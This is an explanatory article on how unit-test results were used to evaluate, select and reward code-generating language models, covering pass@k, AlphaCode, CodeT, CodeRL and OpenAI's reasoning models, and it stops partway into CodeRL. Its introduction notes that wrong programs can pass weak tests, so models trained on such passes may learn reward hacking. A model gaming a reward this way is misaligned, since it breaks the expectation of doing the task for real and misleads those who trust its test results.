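# Unit tests as a reward for code-generating models before reasoning models

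## Code generation, unit tests and how success is counted

Code generation, called program synthesis in older literature, is the automatic writing of a program from a description of what it should do. Since about 2021 the usual tool has been a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Public repositories hold a great deal of source code, from which such a network can learn to follow a problem statement with a program. Unlike essays and translations, programs can be checked by a machine, which runs the program on an input whose correct output is known and compares the two outputs. A unit test is an input paired with its expected output, or an assertion in code that does the same job.

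From 2022 to late 2024, researchers who worked with large language models used test results in two ways besides grading. They sampled many programs for one problem and kept those that passed, and they turned the results into a reward for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher numbers. Both uses had precursors in earlier work with smaller networks. The period ends with the first reasoning models, language models that learn by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Throughout this work, wrong programs sometimes passed the tests, and a model that trains on such passes may learn reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

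### One problem, from statement to verdict

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) prints in full a problem called "Backspace" from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The problem gives two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. A typist goes through *s* letter by letter and, at each letter, either types it or presses Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with *t*, and NO otherwise. The problem statement includes one worked test with four pairs of strings (ababa and ba, ababa and bb, aaa and aaaa, aababa and ababa), for which the expected output is YES, NO, NO, YES. The program is limited to two seconds and 256 MB of memory.

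A correct solution compares *s* and *t* from the end. If their last letters match, it removes both and continues. If they differ, it removes the last two letters of *s*, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. Once no letters of *t* remain, the answer is YES.

When a script runs a language model's program for this problem, there are four possible outcomes, which Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, label CompileError, RuntimeError, FailedTest and PassedTest. A program with a missing bracket never starts, which is a compile error. (In Python this is essentially a syntax error; Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, detected these by trying to load each program as a module.) A program that reads the last letter of *t* when *t* is already empty starts and then crashes, which is a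 runtime error. A program that only checks whether the letters of *t* occur somewhere in *s* in the right order runs to the end and prints YES, YES, NO, YES. Its second answer is wrong, so the outcome is a failed test. A program passes only if its output is right on every test.

The script runs the generated code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because nobody has read the code before it runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, describes a sandbox in which a container runtime emulates the host machine's resources and firewall rules block all network connections except those the experiment needs.

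The test in the statement is an example test, which anyone attempting the problem may see, and it is weak. The single line `print("YES" if s.endswith(t) else "NO")` gets all four pairs right but is not a correct solution. From *abc* the typist can reach *a* (type a, type b, press Backspace in place of c), although *abc* does not end in *a*. Contest sites therefore judge submissions on hidden tests, which the contestant does not see. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of translating line-by-line pseudocode into C++, used the same division. Its system could run candidate programs against the public tests while it searched, but the final program also had to pass the hidden tests.

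The share of failures under each verdict depends on the model. Compile errors made up 88.7% of the failures in Kulal and colleagues' search. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues found syntax errors in about 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems, but in only about 3% of those from GPT-Neo, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on such problems. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), over 63% of the failures of the largest model tested, with 137 billion parameters, were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. The tasks and languages differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a reward for merely compiling would help a stronger model less, because nearly all of its programs already compile.

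### Why researchers stopped comparing text

Before it became standard to run generated programs, researchers mostly scored them by their resemblance to a reference solution. They checked for an exact match or computed BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short token sequences two texts share. But programs can be written differently and still do the same thing. Kulal and colleagues give the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which behave identically when *b* is a Boolean but fail an exact match. Renaming variables also lowers BLEU without changing what the program does.

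BLEU scores do not reliably show whether a program is correct. When Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs, the two distributions overlapped heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model that solved fewer problems could have a higher BLEU score. GPT-Neo solved 1.12% of their problems and the smallest GPT-2 model solved 0.40%, yet the GPT-2 model had the higher BLEU on interview-level problems (29.7 against 29.1) and competition problems (30.2 against 29.3). Both models also had higher BLEU on competition problems than on introductory ones, although they solved a smaller share of them.

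*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that execution-based measures depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests, as the one-line Backspace program shows.

### Counting success: pass@k and n@k

A language model samples its output, so the same prompt yields a different program each time, and one has to decide how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the judging tests. Kulal and colleagues had used it by simply drawing *k* programs per problem and looking. Chen and colleagues point out that this can give a high variance. They drew a larger number *n* (200 in their experiments), counted the *c* programs that passed, and averaged the following over all problems:

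$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick *k* programs from the wrong ones, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* from all of them. It is therefore the chance that *k* programs from the pile are all wrong. (The 2024 survey describes *c* as the number of correct programs among the *k* selected. It has to be the number among all *n*, as Chen and colleagues define it.)

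If a model writes 20 programs for one problem and 2 are correct, pass@1 is 2/20, or 0.10. For *k* = 5, there are 8,568 ways to pick five wrong programs and 15,504 ways to pick any five, so pass@5 = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 0.447. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 from the success rate instead, as 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.410, gives a biased estimate. The rate of 0.10 is itself an estimate from 20 samples, and because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p*, errors in that rate on average make the chance that all *k* programs fail look too large, and pass@k too small.

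Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* programs is correct, which is equivalent to using the judging tests to choose among the samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also chose one of the 100 samples without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. The chosen program was correct for 44.5% of problems.

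For contests, where a wrong submission carries a penalty, Li and colleagues use n@k, the share of problems solved when the system samples *k* programs but may submit only *n* of them. Here *n* is the number of submissions, not the size of the pile in the formula above. The system may choose its submissions using only what a contestant could know, which includes the example tests but not the hidden ones. In the toy case, suppose that six of the 20 programs pass the example tests: the two correct ones and four that are wrong in the same way as the one-line Backspace program. Submitting three of these six at random succeeds with probability 1 − 4/20, so 3@20 is 0.80. Submitting three of all 20 at random would succeed with probability 0.28. If the system may submit everything it samples, k@k equals pass@k, so pass@k is an upper bound on what any selection method can reach.

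### The four datasets

Most of the results from this period come from four collections of problems.

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval with Codex. It has 164 Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because the model's training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Each prompt contains a function header and a description, usually with some examples, but not the separate tests used to check the program.

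MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers, with three assertions each. The standard prompt includes all three, so the model's input contains the tests used to judge its code.

APPS, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from sites such as Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, half for training and half for testing. Problems in the test set have 21.2 tests each on average. The model receives the problem statement, including any examples, but not the test suite.

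CodeContests, a dataset from Li and colleagues, has 13,328 training, 117 validation and 165 test problems drawn from Codeforces and older collections. A test problem has on average 1.7 example tests, 9.4 hidden tests and 192.7 tests that the team generated by altering existing inputs. The model is given only the example tests, which are part of the problem statement.

### Turning a verdict into a training signal

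Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes the tokens of a human solution more probable, which penalizes every other program, including correct ones. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, call this problem program aliasing. Many programs satisfy a specification, but the training objective rewards only the one in the dataset.

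Reinforcement learning changes the objective to the expected reward. Write *D* for the problem description, *W* for a program, *r(W)* for the number it receives after running, and *p_θ(W | D)* for the probability that a model with parameters *θ* writes *W*. In this role the model goes by the name of policy. The quantity to maximise is the sum of *p_θ(W | D) r(W)* over all possible programs. Nobody can compute that sum, and a compiler's verdict has no derivative with respect to the network's parameters. But the reward of a given program does not depend on *θ*; only its probability does. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the whole sum becomes an average over programs that the model itself writes:

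$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(W)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(W \mid D) \,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and its simplest form, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. One samples a program, runs it to get a score, and adjusts the parameters to raise the program's log-probability in proportion to the score, or lower it if the score is negative. The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same score applies to every token. If one wrong sign gives a thirty-line program a negative score, the update also makes the other twenty-nine lines less likely.

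The main obstacle is that most samples fail. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, a failing program contributes nothing to the update. Suppose a single adjustable parameter sets the chance of success *p* through a logistic curve. The expected gradient is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time and about 0.001 for one that must write and run about a thousand programs to get one success. Negative rewards for failure give every sample some effect, but they only lower the probability of one wrong program and don't indicate which of the many alternatives is right.

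The models of 2021 often produced few or no correct programs. Many of the MBPP problems that Austin and colleagues' models solved had only one or two correct programs among 80 samples. On APPS, GPT-Neo solved none of the 1,000 competition-level problems. Across the whole dataset, its programs passed 10.15% of the individual tests but solved only 1.12% of the problems outright, so an all-or-nothing reward discards whatever information the partial passes carry. Kulal and colleagues had run into the same problem while searching for programs and had used the compiler's error messages to find the faulty line, but the line number in the message missed the actual mistake 21.7% of the time.

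### Precursors in small languages

Researchers were training models on the results of executing code before large language models existed. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. The dataset had 80,654 examples based on Wikipedia tables. They used reinforcement learning only for the part of the query that lists its conditions ("older than 18 and male"), because the order of conditions does not affect the result, but supervised training would penalise a correct query for listing them in a different order from the example. The reward was −2 for an invalid query, −1 for a valid query with the wrong result and +1 for the right result. Training began with supervised learning and then switched to the reward.

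In their abstract, Zhong and colleagues credited reinforcement learning with execution in the loop for raising execution accuracy from 35.9% to 59.4%. But in the paper's comparison of variants, the same network without reinforcement learning already reached 57.1%, so the reward added 2.3 points and the rest came from a better architecture. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later work also found only a limited gain from reinforcement learning here, and attributed this to needlessly modelling the query as an ordered sequence. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledged that a reward based on the result cannot distinguish a correct query from a wrong one that returns the same figure. For example, a query that counts names and a query that counts social security numbers can return the same figure, although only one of them answers the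 question.

Bunel and colleagues worked with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a small agent around a grid. The model received five pairs of before-and-after grids and had to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The reward was 1 if the program also handled an unseen sixth pair, and 0 otherwise. They included the sixth pair, which works much like a hidden test, to discourage programs that fit only the five visible pairs.

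| Training method | Correct, top program (%) | Correct program among top 50 (%) | Identical to reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.91 | 86.37 | 39.94 |
| REINFORCE | 68.39 | not reported | 34.74 |
| Reward over the likeliest programs | 75.72 | 83.49 | 8.21 |
| The same, with a diversity objective | 76.20 | 85.86 | 31.25 |
| The same, plus a bonus for short running time | 77.12 | 85.38 | 32.17 |

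Plain REINFORCE made the model worse, and its accuracy fell to zero when it was trained on 10,000 examples instead of a million. Bunel and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model already trained with supervision keeps sampling the same few programs. To avoid this, they listed the most likely programs by beam search, which extends several promising candidates in parallel, and computed the expected reward over that list directly. The diversity objective instead maximises the chance that at least one of *C* programs is correct, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶜ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct programs on the list. This is the shortcut formula for pass@k, used as a training target, and Bunel and colleagues note that it assumes one can recognise the correct program among the *C*.

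The reward improved the success rate of the model's top program by up to five points, but supervised training alone still did best when a success by any of 50 programs counted. The top candidates of the model trained with the plain reward had become variations on one program, padded with moves that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. Bunel and colleagues also could not reach high performance by reinforcement learning without supervised training first.

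Both languages are small. The version of Karel they used has loops and conditionals but no variables, and every query in the Seq2SQL dataset fills in the same template. Le and colleagues, who worked in Python, cite both papers as related work and say that their own differs because it is not restricted to such specialised languages.

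## AlphaCode: choosing among a million samples by running them

A hundred Codex samples often included a correct program, but a contestant could not have told which one. DeepMind's AlphaCode faced this difficulty on a much larger scale. It generated up to a million programs for each problem, ran them, and submitted at most ten. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* announced the system on 2 February 2022, and *Science* published the AlphaCode paper that December.

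### Learning from other people's verdicts

Li and colleagues began with 715 GB of public GitHub code in twelve programming languages. Their network has an encoder, which reads the problem statement, and a decoder, which writes the program token by token. They built it in five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters. In pre-training, they cut each file at a random point, gave the first part to the encoder and trained the decoder to write the rest. A one-billion-parameter model later solved 21.5% of the validation problems with this pre-training and 10.5% without it, measured at 10@100k (ten submissions from 100,000 samples).

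Because DeepMind planned to draw so many samples, it also designed the network for speed. A standard transformer stores keys and values, the data it uses to look back at earlier tokens, separately for each attention head. Sharing one set among all the heads in a layer raised the one-billion-parameter model's speed from 0.37 to 4.74 samples per second on each of Google's TPU chips, and the solve rate changed little.

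The model was then fine-tuned on CodeContests, where each training problem comes with hundreds of programs submitted to contest sites. Only 27% of the C++ submissions and 47% of the Python ones are correct, so plain imitation would teach the model to write wrong programs too. Li and colleagues used two techniques to learn from the incorrect submissions anyway. In value conditioning, they added a line to the top of the problem statement that recorded whether the submission was correct. When the trained model later wrote its own programs, that line always read CORRECT SOLUTION. In value prediction, they added a training task in which a small extra network classified each submission as correct or incorrect from the decoder's internal representation of it. The system did not use this classifier when generating programs.

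The only test results used in AlphaCode's training were verdicts on programs written by human contestants. Nobody ran the model's own programs during training to reward or penalise them. The system tested the model's samples only after training, when choosing what to submit.

### GOLD

The fine-tuning objective does come from reinforcement learning. GOLD is an offline method, which means that the model learns from a fixed set of programs, in this case the human submissions, and not from programs it samples as it trains. Its purpose is to ease a mismatch between imitation and contests. Ordinary training pushes the model to give some probability to every solution in the dataset, including odd ones, whereas in a contest one correct program among the ten is enough. Li and colleagues use this gradient:

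$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{GOLD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{s} P_\theta(s)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(s)$$

The sum runs over the tokens *s* of a human solution, and *P_θ(s)* is the probability the model currently gives each token. Without the factor *P_θ(s)*, this would be the ordinary supervised gradient. Since *P* ∇log *P* equals ∇*P*, the factor means that training raises the probabilities themselves rather than their logarithms. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore counts 400 times as much as going from 0.001 to 0.002, whereas in logarithms the two steps count equally. As a result, training mainly strengthens the ways of writing a solution to which the model already gives high probability.

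In practice Li and colleagues softened the weight to the square root of the probability, with a floor of 0.05. A token with a probability of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, one with 0.01 gets 0.1, and any token below 0.0025 gets 0.05. As with the policy gradient, tokens that the model would often write itself count for more, but here the weight replaces sampling. The formula has no *r(W)*, so no program has to run.

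### Sampling, and the first cut

For each problem, the system wrote half of its samples in Python and half in C++. Codeforces problems carry tags such as "greedy" or "number theory" and difficulty ratings from 800 to 3500. Contestants cannot see these during the contest, so Li and colleagues put randomly chosen tags and ratings into the prompt for every sample.

The hints change what the model writes. One validation problem gives a prime *P* and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide *P*. The numbers 2 and *P* − 1 both leave 1, so a program can print them without searching. Over 2,048 samples, the model solved the problem 29 times with the tag "number theory" and 9 times with "brute force". With about a thousand samples per problem, however, varying the tags helped at least as much as supplying the true ones. The one-billion-parameter model solved 13.3%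 of problems at 10@1024 with the true tags, 13.5% with fresh random tags for every sample, and 11.9% when all samples for a problem shared one random set.

The system then ran every sample on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. For the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, and 92% of problems had at least one passing sample. At that rate, a million samples would leave 7,300 programs, far too many for ten submissions. Most of these may well be wrong, because example tests are weak, as the one-line program for "Backspace" showed. If 5% of them, or 365 programs, are correct, ten random picks have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including a correct one. Ten random picks from the unfiltered million would have about a 0.4% chance.

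The 5% is only an illustration, and the 0.73% is an average over problems that differ widely. The share of samples that passed the example tests was clearly above zero for only slightly more than a third of the problems, and the system solved about that many.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Picking randomly from the survivors wastes submissions, because many of the 7,300 programs differ in their variable names and layout but do the same thing. To find these duplicates, Li and colleagues trained a second network to write more test inputs from the problem statement, ran the surviving programs on them, and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. The network did not write expected outputs, which clustering does not need. For "Backspace", the pair *abc* and *a* would separate the one-line program, which prints NO, from a correct one, which prints YES, but the procedure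 does not show which answer is right.

The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to agree. In the example above, the 365 correct programs agree on every valid input and form one cluster. If the wrong programs form six clusters of 800 and a scatter of small ones, the correct cluster is the seventh largest, and the seventh submission solves the problem. If they form ten clusters of 400 instead, no correct program is submitted. Clustering replaces a 40% chance of success with an outcome that depends on how many wrong clusters are larger than the correct one. Invalid inputs can also split the correct cluster, since correct programs may behave differently on them. Li and colleagues used 50 inputs and at most 8,192 programs per problem,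 and using more of either did not help.

The AlphaCode team measured what each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time to a one-billion-parameter model. In the table, "masked-token training" means that the encoder has to fill in blanks in its input, and "tempering" means dividing the network's raw token scores by 0.2 during training, which reduced overfitting.

| Added to the system | 10@1k (%) | 10@100k (%) | 10@1M (%) |
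|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Masked-token training | 6.6 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Tempering | 7.7 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Random tags and ratings | 6.8 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Value conditioning and prediction | 10.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| GOLD | 12.4 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Clustering | 12.2 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

The human verdicts helped most when there were few samples. Value conditioning and prediction added 3.8 points with a thousand samples but only 0.8 with a million, which is within the margin of error. Clustering added nothing with a thousand samples but 4.2 points with a million, from 24.2% to 28.4%. A better-trained model writes a larger share of good programs, but this matters less with a million samples because the difficulty is then in finding the good ones.

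### Results on the dataset and in contests

With clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the validation problems when allowed ten submissions chosen from a million samples per problem. With ten submissions chosen from 100,000 samples, it solved 31.8% of the validation problems and 29.6% of the test problems, which appeared later and had not been used to tune any settings.

The solve rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Without clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% of problems with a thousand samples, 23.9% with ten thousand, 28.2% with a hundred thousand and 31.8% with a million. Each tenfold increase added less than the one before (7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points). Larger models gained more from additional samples. The 9-billion-parameter model also solved 16.9% with a thousand samples but reached only 30.1% with a million.

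Part of the slowdown comes from selection. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the pass@k curve lay well above the 10@k curve, even when 10@k used filtering and clustering. So the million samples contained correct programs for many problems on which the system submitted only wrong ones. When they picked ten samples at random without filtering, the 10@k curve stayed flat, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no more likely to include a correct one than ten picked from a smaller set.

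To compare AlphaCode with human programmers, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They simulated 7,500 TPU chips drawing samples for the length of each contest and submitted the chosen programs after the contests had ended. Codeforces judged them on its own tests, so weaknesses in the CodeContests tests could not affect the results. On average, 54.3% of participants ranked above AlphaCode, which used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. The average combines three runs, at 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%, which differed only in the order of the samples and in the clustering, so chance in selection changed the ranking by several percentage points. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, the average improved to 48.8%, with 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

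Li and colleagues estimate that AlphaCode would have a Codeforces rating of 1238, within the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. That sounds better than its average contest ranking, in the top 54.3%, perhaps because strong contestants enter more contests. AlphaCode solved mostly easy problems. On the CodeContests test set, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 69.5% of problems rated up to 1100 but 7.8% of those rated between 2400 and 2700.

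The simulation also gave AlphaCode one advantage over a real contestant. Some problems accept several different outputs, but an example test shows only one. For these problems, Li and colleagues replaced the example output with the one that most human solutions printed, which nobody could have known during the contest. The change affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

Neither the filtering nor the clustering selects for speed, because the example inputs are small. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) took 44 AlphaCode programs that solved their problems, half in C++ and half in Python, and ran them on the largest inputs each problem allowed. By their count, eight of the 22 C++ programs failed to finish within five seconds (their table of running times shows nine), while the most similar human program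 always finished within that limit. The sample is small and comes from DeepMind's showcase website, and the researchers had to construct the large inputs themselves.

### Does the method depend on the examples?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment but objected to how it reached its results. In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he wrote that there is "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in its approach.

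The number of samples required may grow exponentially with program length, since each additional line could multiply the number of possible mistakes. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve a third of the problems with programs of about 20 lines. A 200-line program, the size of a second-year student assignment, might then need a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰. Davis considers this a reasonable expectation but says only an experiment could settle it.

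Davis also says that AlphaCode is "completely dependent" on the example tests. People find examples useful, he argues, but could solve most problems without them, whereas AlphaCode's success rate "would drop by a factor of about 100". Davis does not show how he arrived at this figure. It matches the share of samples that the filter removes and the worked example above, where filtering raised the chance of success from 0.4% to 40%.

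But the solve rate need not fall in proportion, because on easier problems many of the unfiltered samples are already correct. Li and colleagues' APPS results allow a rough check. For competition-level problems, filtering 1,000 samples from the 12-billion-parameter Codex raised the share solved with one submission from 0.02% to 3.04%, a factor of about 150. For introductory problems, the share rose from 4.14% to 22.78%, a factor of five or six. A one-billion-parameter AlphaCode model gained far less. With five submissions, it solved 7.06% of competition-level problems unfiltered and 7.75% when the five came from 50,000 filtered samples. The AlphaCode figures call for caution, because filtering from only 1,000 samples gave 4.58%, below the unfiltered result, and the APPS tests are weak. Still, the results suggest that a factor of 100 holds for a weak model on hard problems but not in general.

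The objection in principle remains that the system would have nothing to filter with if a problem came without examples. Five months later, *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets the model write the tests. These researchers worked at Microsoft and are a different group from Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote the Codex paper. They deleted all examples from the problem statements, then had the same model produce a batch of programs and a batch of assertions for each problem. Each assertion contained an input and a guess at the correct output. To get assertions, they left the function's body empty, added a comment about checking its correctness, and let the model continue from the word "assert".

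Many of those guesses are wrong, so CodeT does not rely on any single test. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, the programs must return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests and scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT submits one of the pair. In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs because they considered tests the better evidence. In the example, this lowers the pair's score to 4.24, still above 4.

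The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. It fails when the model consistently misreads a problem. One HumanEval problem asks for "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first element plus the last. The programs in the top-ranked group added up the whole list instead. With an older Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had also written a correct program.

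CodeT worked well on short problems. With code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model tested, it raised the share of problems solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. A copy of AlphaCode's clustering, run without the example filter, reached 55.1% on HumanEval, so AlphaCode's method helped somewhat even without examples, at least on easy functions.

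For the contest problems in CodeContests, Chen, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from the same Codex model. In a further experiment, they added one example test to the prompt and could also use it to filter the programs.

| Method of choosing | Example in the prompt | One submission (%) | Ten submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| CodeT | no | 2.1 | 5.3 |
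| None | yes | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| CodeT | yes | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| Filter by the example | yes | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Filter by the example, then CodeT | yes | 9.6 | 13.7 |

Without any supplied examples, CodeT tripled the success rate, but only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Filtering with a single supplied example was about three times as effective as using all the tests the model wrote for itself, and adding CodeT to the filter made the result slightly worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute CodeT's weak results to the poor quality of the tests generated for hard problems. A model that cannot solve a problem also has trouble working out the correct output for a given input, unless the input is very simple.

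CodeT's results therefore counter Davis's objection for problems that the model can nearly solve anyway. For contest problems, most of his objection still holds, though the factor he gave does not. Using no examples at all, instead of filtering with them, cut this model's success rate by a factor of about five with one submission and less than three with ten. Nobody in this exchange ran AlphaCode itself without examples.

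The table also shows that very little was lost in selecting from 1,000 programs when the prompt contained one good example. At least one of the programs was correct for 15.2% of the problems, and ten filtered submissions solved 14.5%. The wide gap that Li and colleagues found between 10@k and pass@k arises at AlphaCode's scale of sampling, where thousands of wrong programs pass the examples.

CodeT has stayed in use longer than the models it was built on. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests to discard invalid tests, where CodeT used it to choose programs.

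### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) described a successor built on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model. The overall method stayed the same. The team fine-tuned several versions of the model in two rounds, both with GOLD, on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and again drew up to a million samples, now only in C++. The example tests removed about 95% of the samples, compared with more than 99% for the first AlphaCode, and left 50,000 candidates on average. The system grouped these into clusters and kept the ten largest. A second Gemini model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a program is correct, then chose one program from each cluster.

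On 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The report places AlphaCode 2 ahead of 85% of participants on average. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match the original's performance with a million.

The better model needed one sample for every 10,000 the earlier model used, so the number of samples required depends at least as much on the quality of the model as on the length of the program. This doesn't test Davis's prediction about programs of 200 lines, because contest solutions stayed short. Google DeepMind comes close to agreeing with him about the dependence on examples. It says the system "relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad code samples" and remained too costly to operate at scale. The score rose above the 90th percentile when human programmers specified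 additional properties to filter by.

### Selection by hand against selection by the model

Engineers designed all these selection procedures. Reasoning models made it possible to test whether a model could learn to do the checking itself. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two such models. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's o1 with additional reinforcement learning on programming. It also used an elaborate selection procedure, modelled on AlphaCode's, that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The second, o3, was a later model with more reinforcement learning and no such procedure.

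For o1-ioi, OpenAI split each olympiad problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model wrote generators for random test inputs and validators to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, then clustered programs by their outputs on 256 of these inputs. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

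| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, no hand-built selection | 2724 |

Filtering by example tests, the older technique, added 285 rating points to the o1-ioi system's score, and the system's other techniques added 122 combined. o3 scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system, a larger gain than either.

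At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points. Choosing its 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection procedure therefore recovered 57 of the roughly 206 points between random choice and 10,000 submissions. AlphaCode showed the same kind of loss between pass@k and 10@k. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem.

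Part of the explanation is that o3 runs its programs against the public tests and revises them before it answers. For problems where an answer is hard to check, it often also writes a slow but simple program, runs both programs on small random inputs and compares the outputs. As in CodeT, the model produces its own tests, but o3 gets the expected outputs by running the simple program, whereas CodeT's model had to guess them. OpenAI reports that this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone programming it.

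OpenAI still used a simple, human-chosen rule to select among o3's samples for the olympiad problems. It drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The supplied examples also remained in use, since the Codeforces prompts contained them and o3 tested its programs on them. The two systems differ in how much training they received, and OpenAI does not report what the hand-built selection procedure would have added to o3. Still, the results show that a model with enough reinforcement learning could outperform a weaker one that had the best selection procedure its engineers could devise.

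Researchers outside OpenAI continued to use hand-built selection. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues sampled programs from gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. They clustered the programs by behaviour, ranked the clusters and submitted from them in turn. This earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad, which they say was the first with an open-weight model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined the two approaches, using reinforcement learning on the results of running programs and then repeatedly refining the answers at test time.

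## CodeRL: training on test outcomes with a learned critic

Le and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built CodeRL in the same year as AlphaCode. AlphaCode ran its own programs only after training, whereas CodeRL also ran them during training and turned each outcome into a reward. CodeRL was much smaller, with 770 million parameters to AlphaCode's 41 billion, and wrote only Python. It consists of a training method and a separate procedure, critic sampling, which tests and rewrites programs when the trained model is given a new problem. Its best-known scores come from using both, so it is hard to tell from them how much the training alone achieved.

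### Warm start and samples

CodeRL started from CodeT5, an encoder-decoder network trained to fill in masked stretches of public source code. Le and colleagues pre-trained it on about ten times as much code, a Python dataset of 10.5 billion tokens, and added a second task, continuing a file from a random point, as in AlphaCode. This pre-training took about three weeks on 16 A100 GPUs.

The next step was the warm start, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human solutions. The 5,000 training problems of APPS come with about 23 correct programs each, and the model went through them up to ten times, which took about 30 hours on one processor. Without this preparation, a model would seldom find a program worth rewarding, because there are so many possible programs. Bunel and colleagues had needed the same preparation even in the tiny Karel language.

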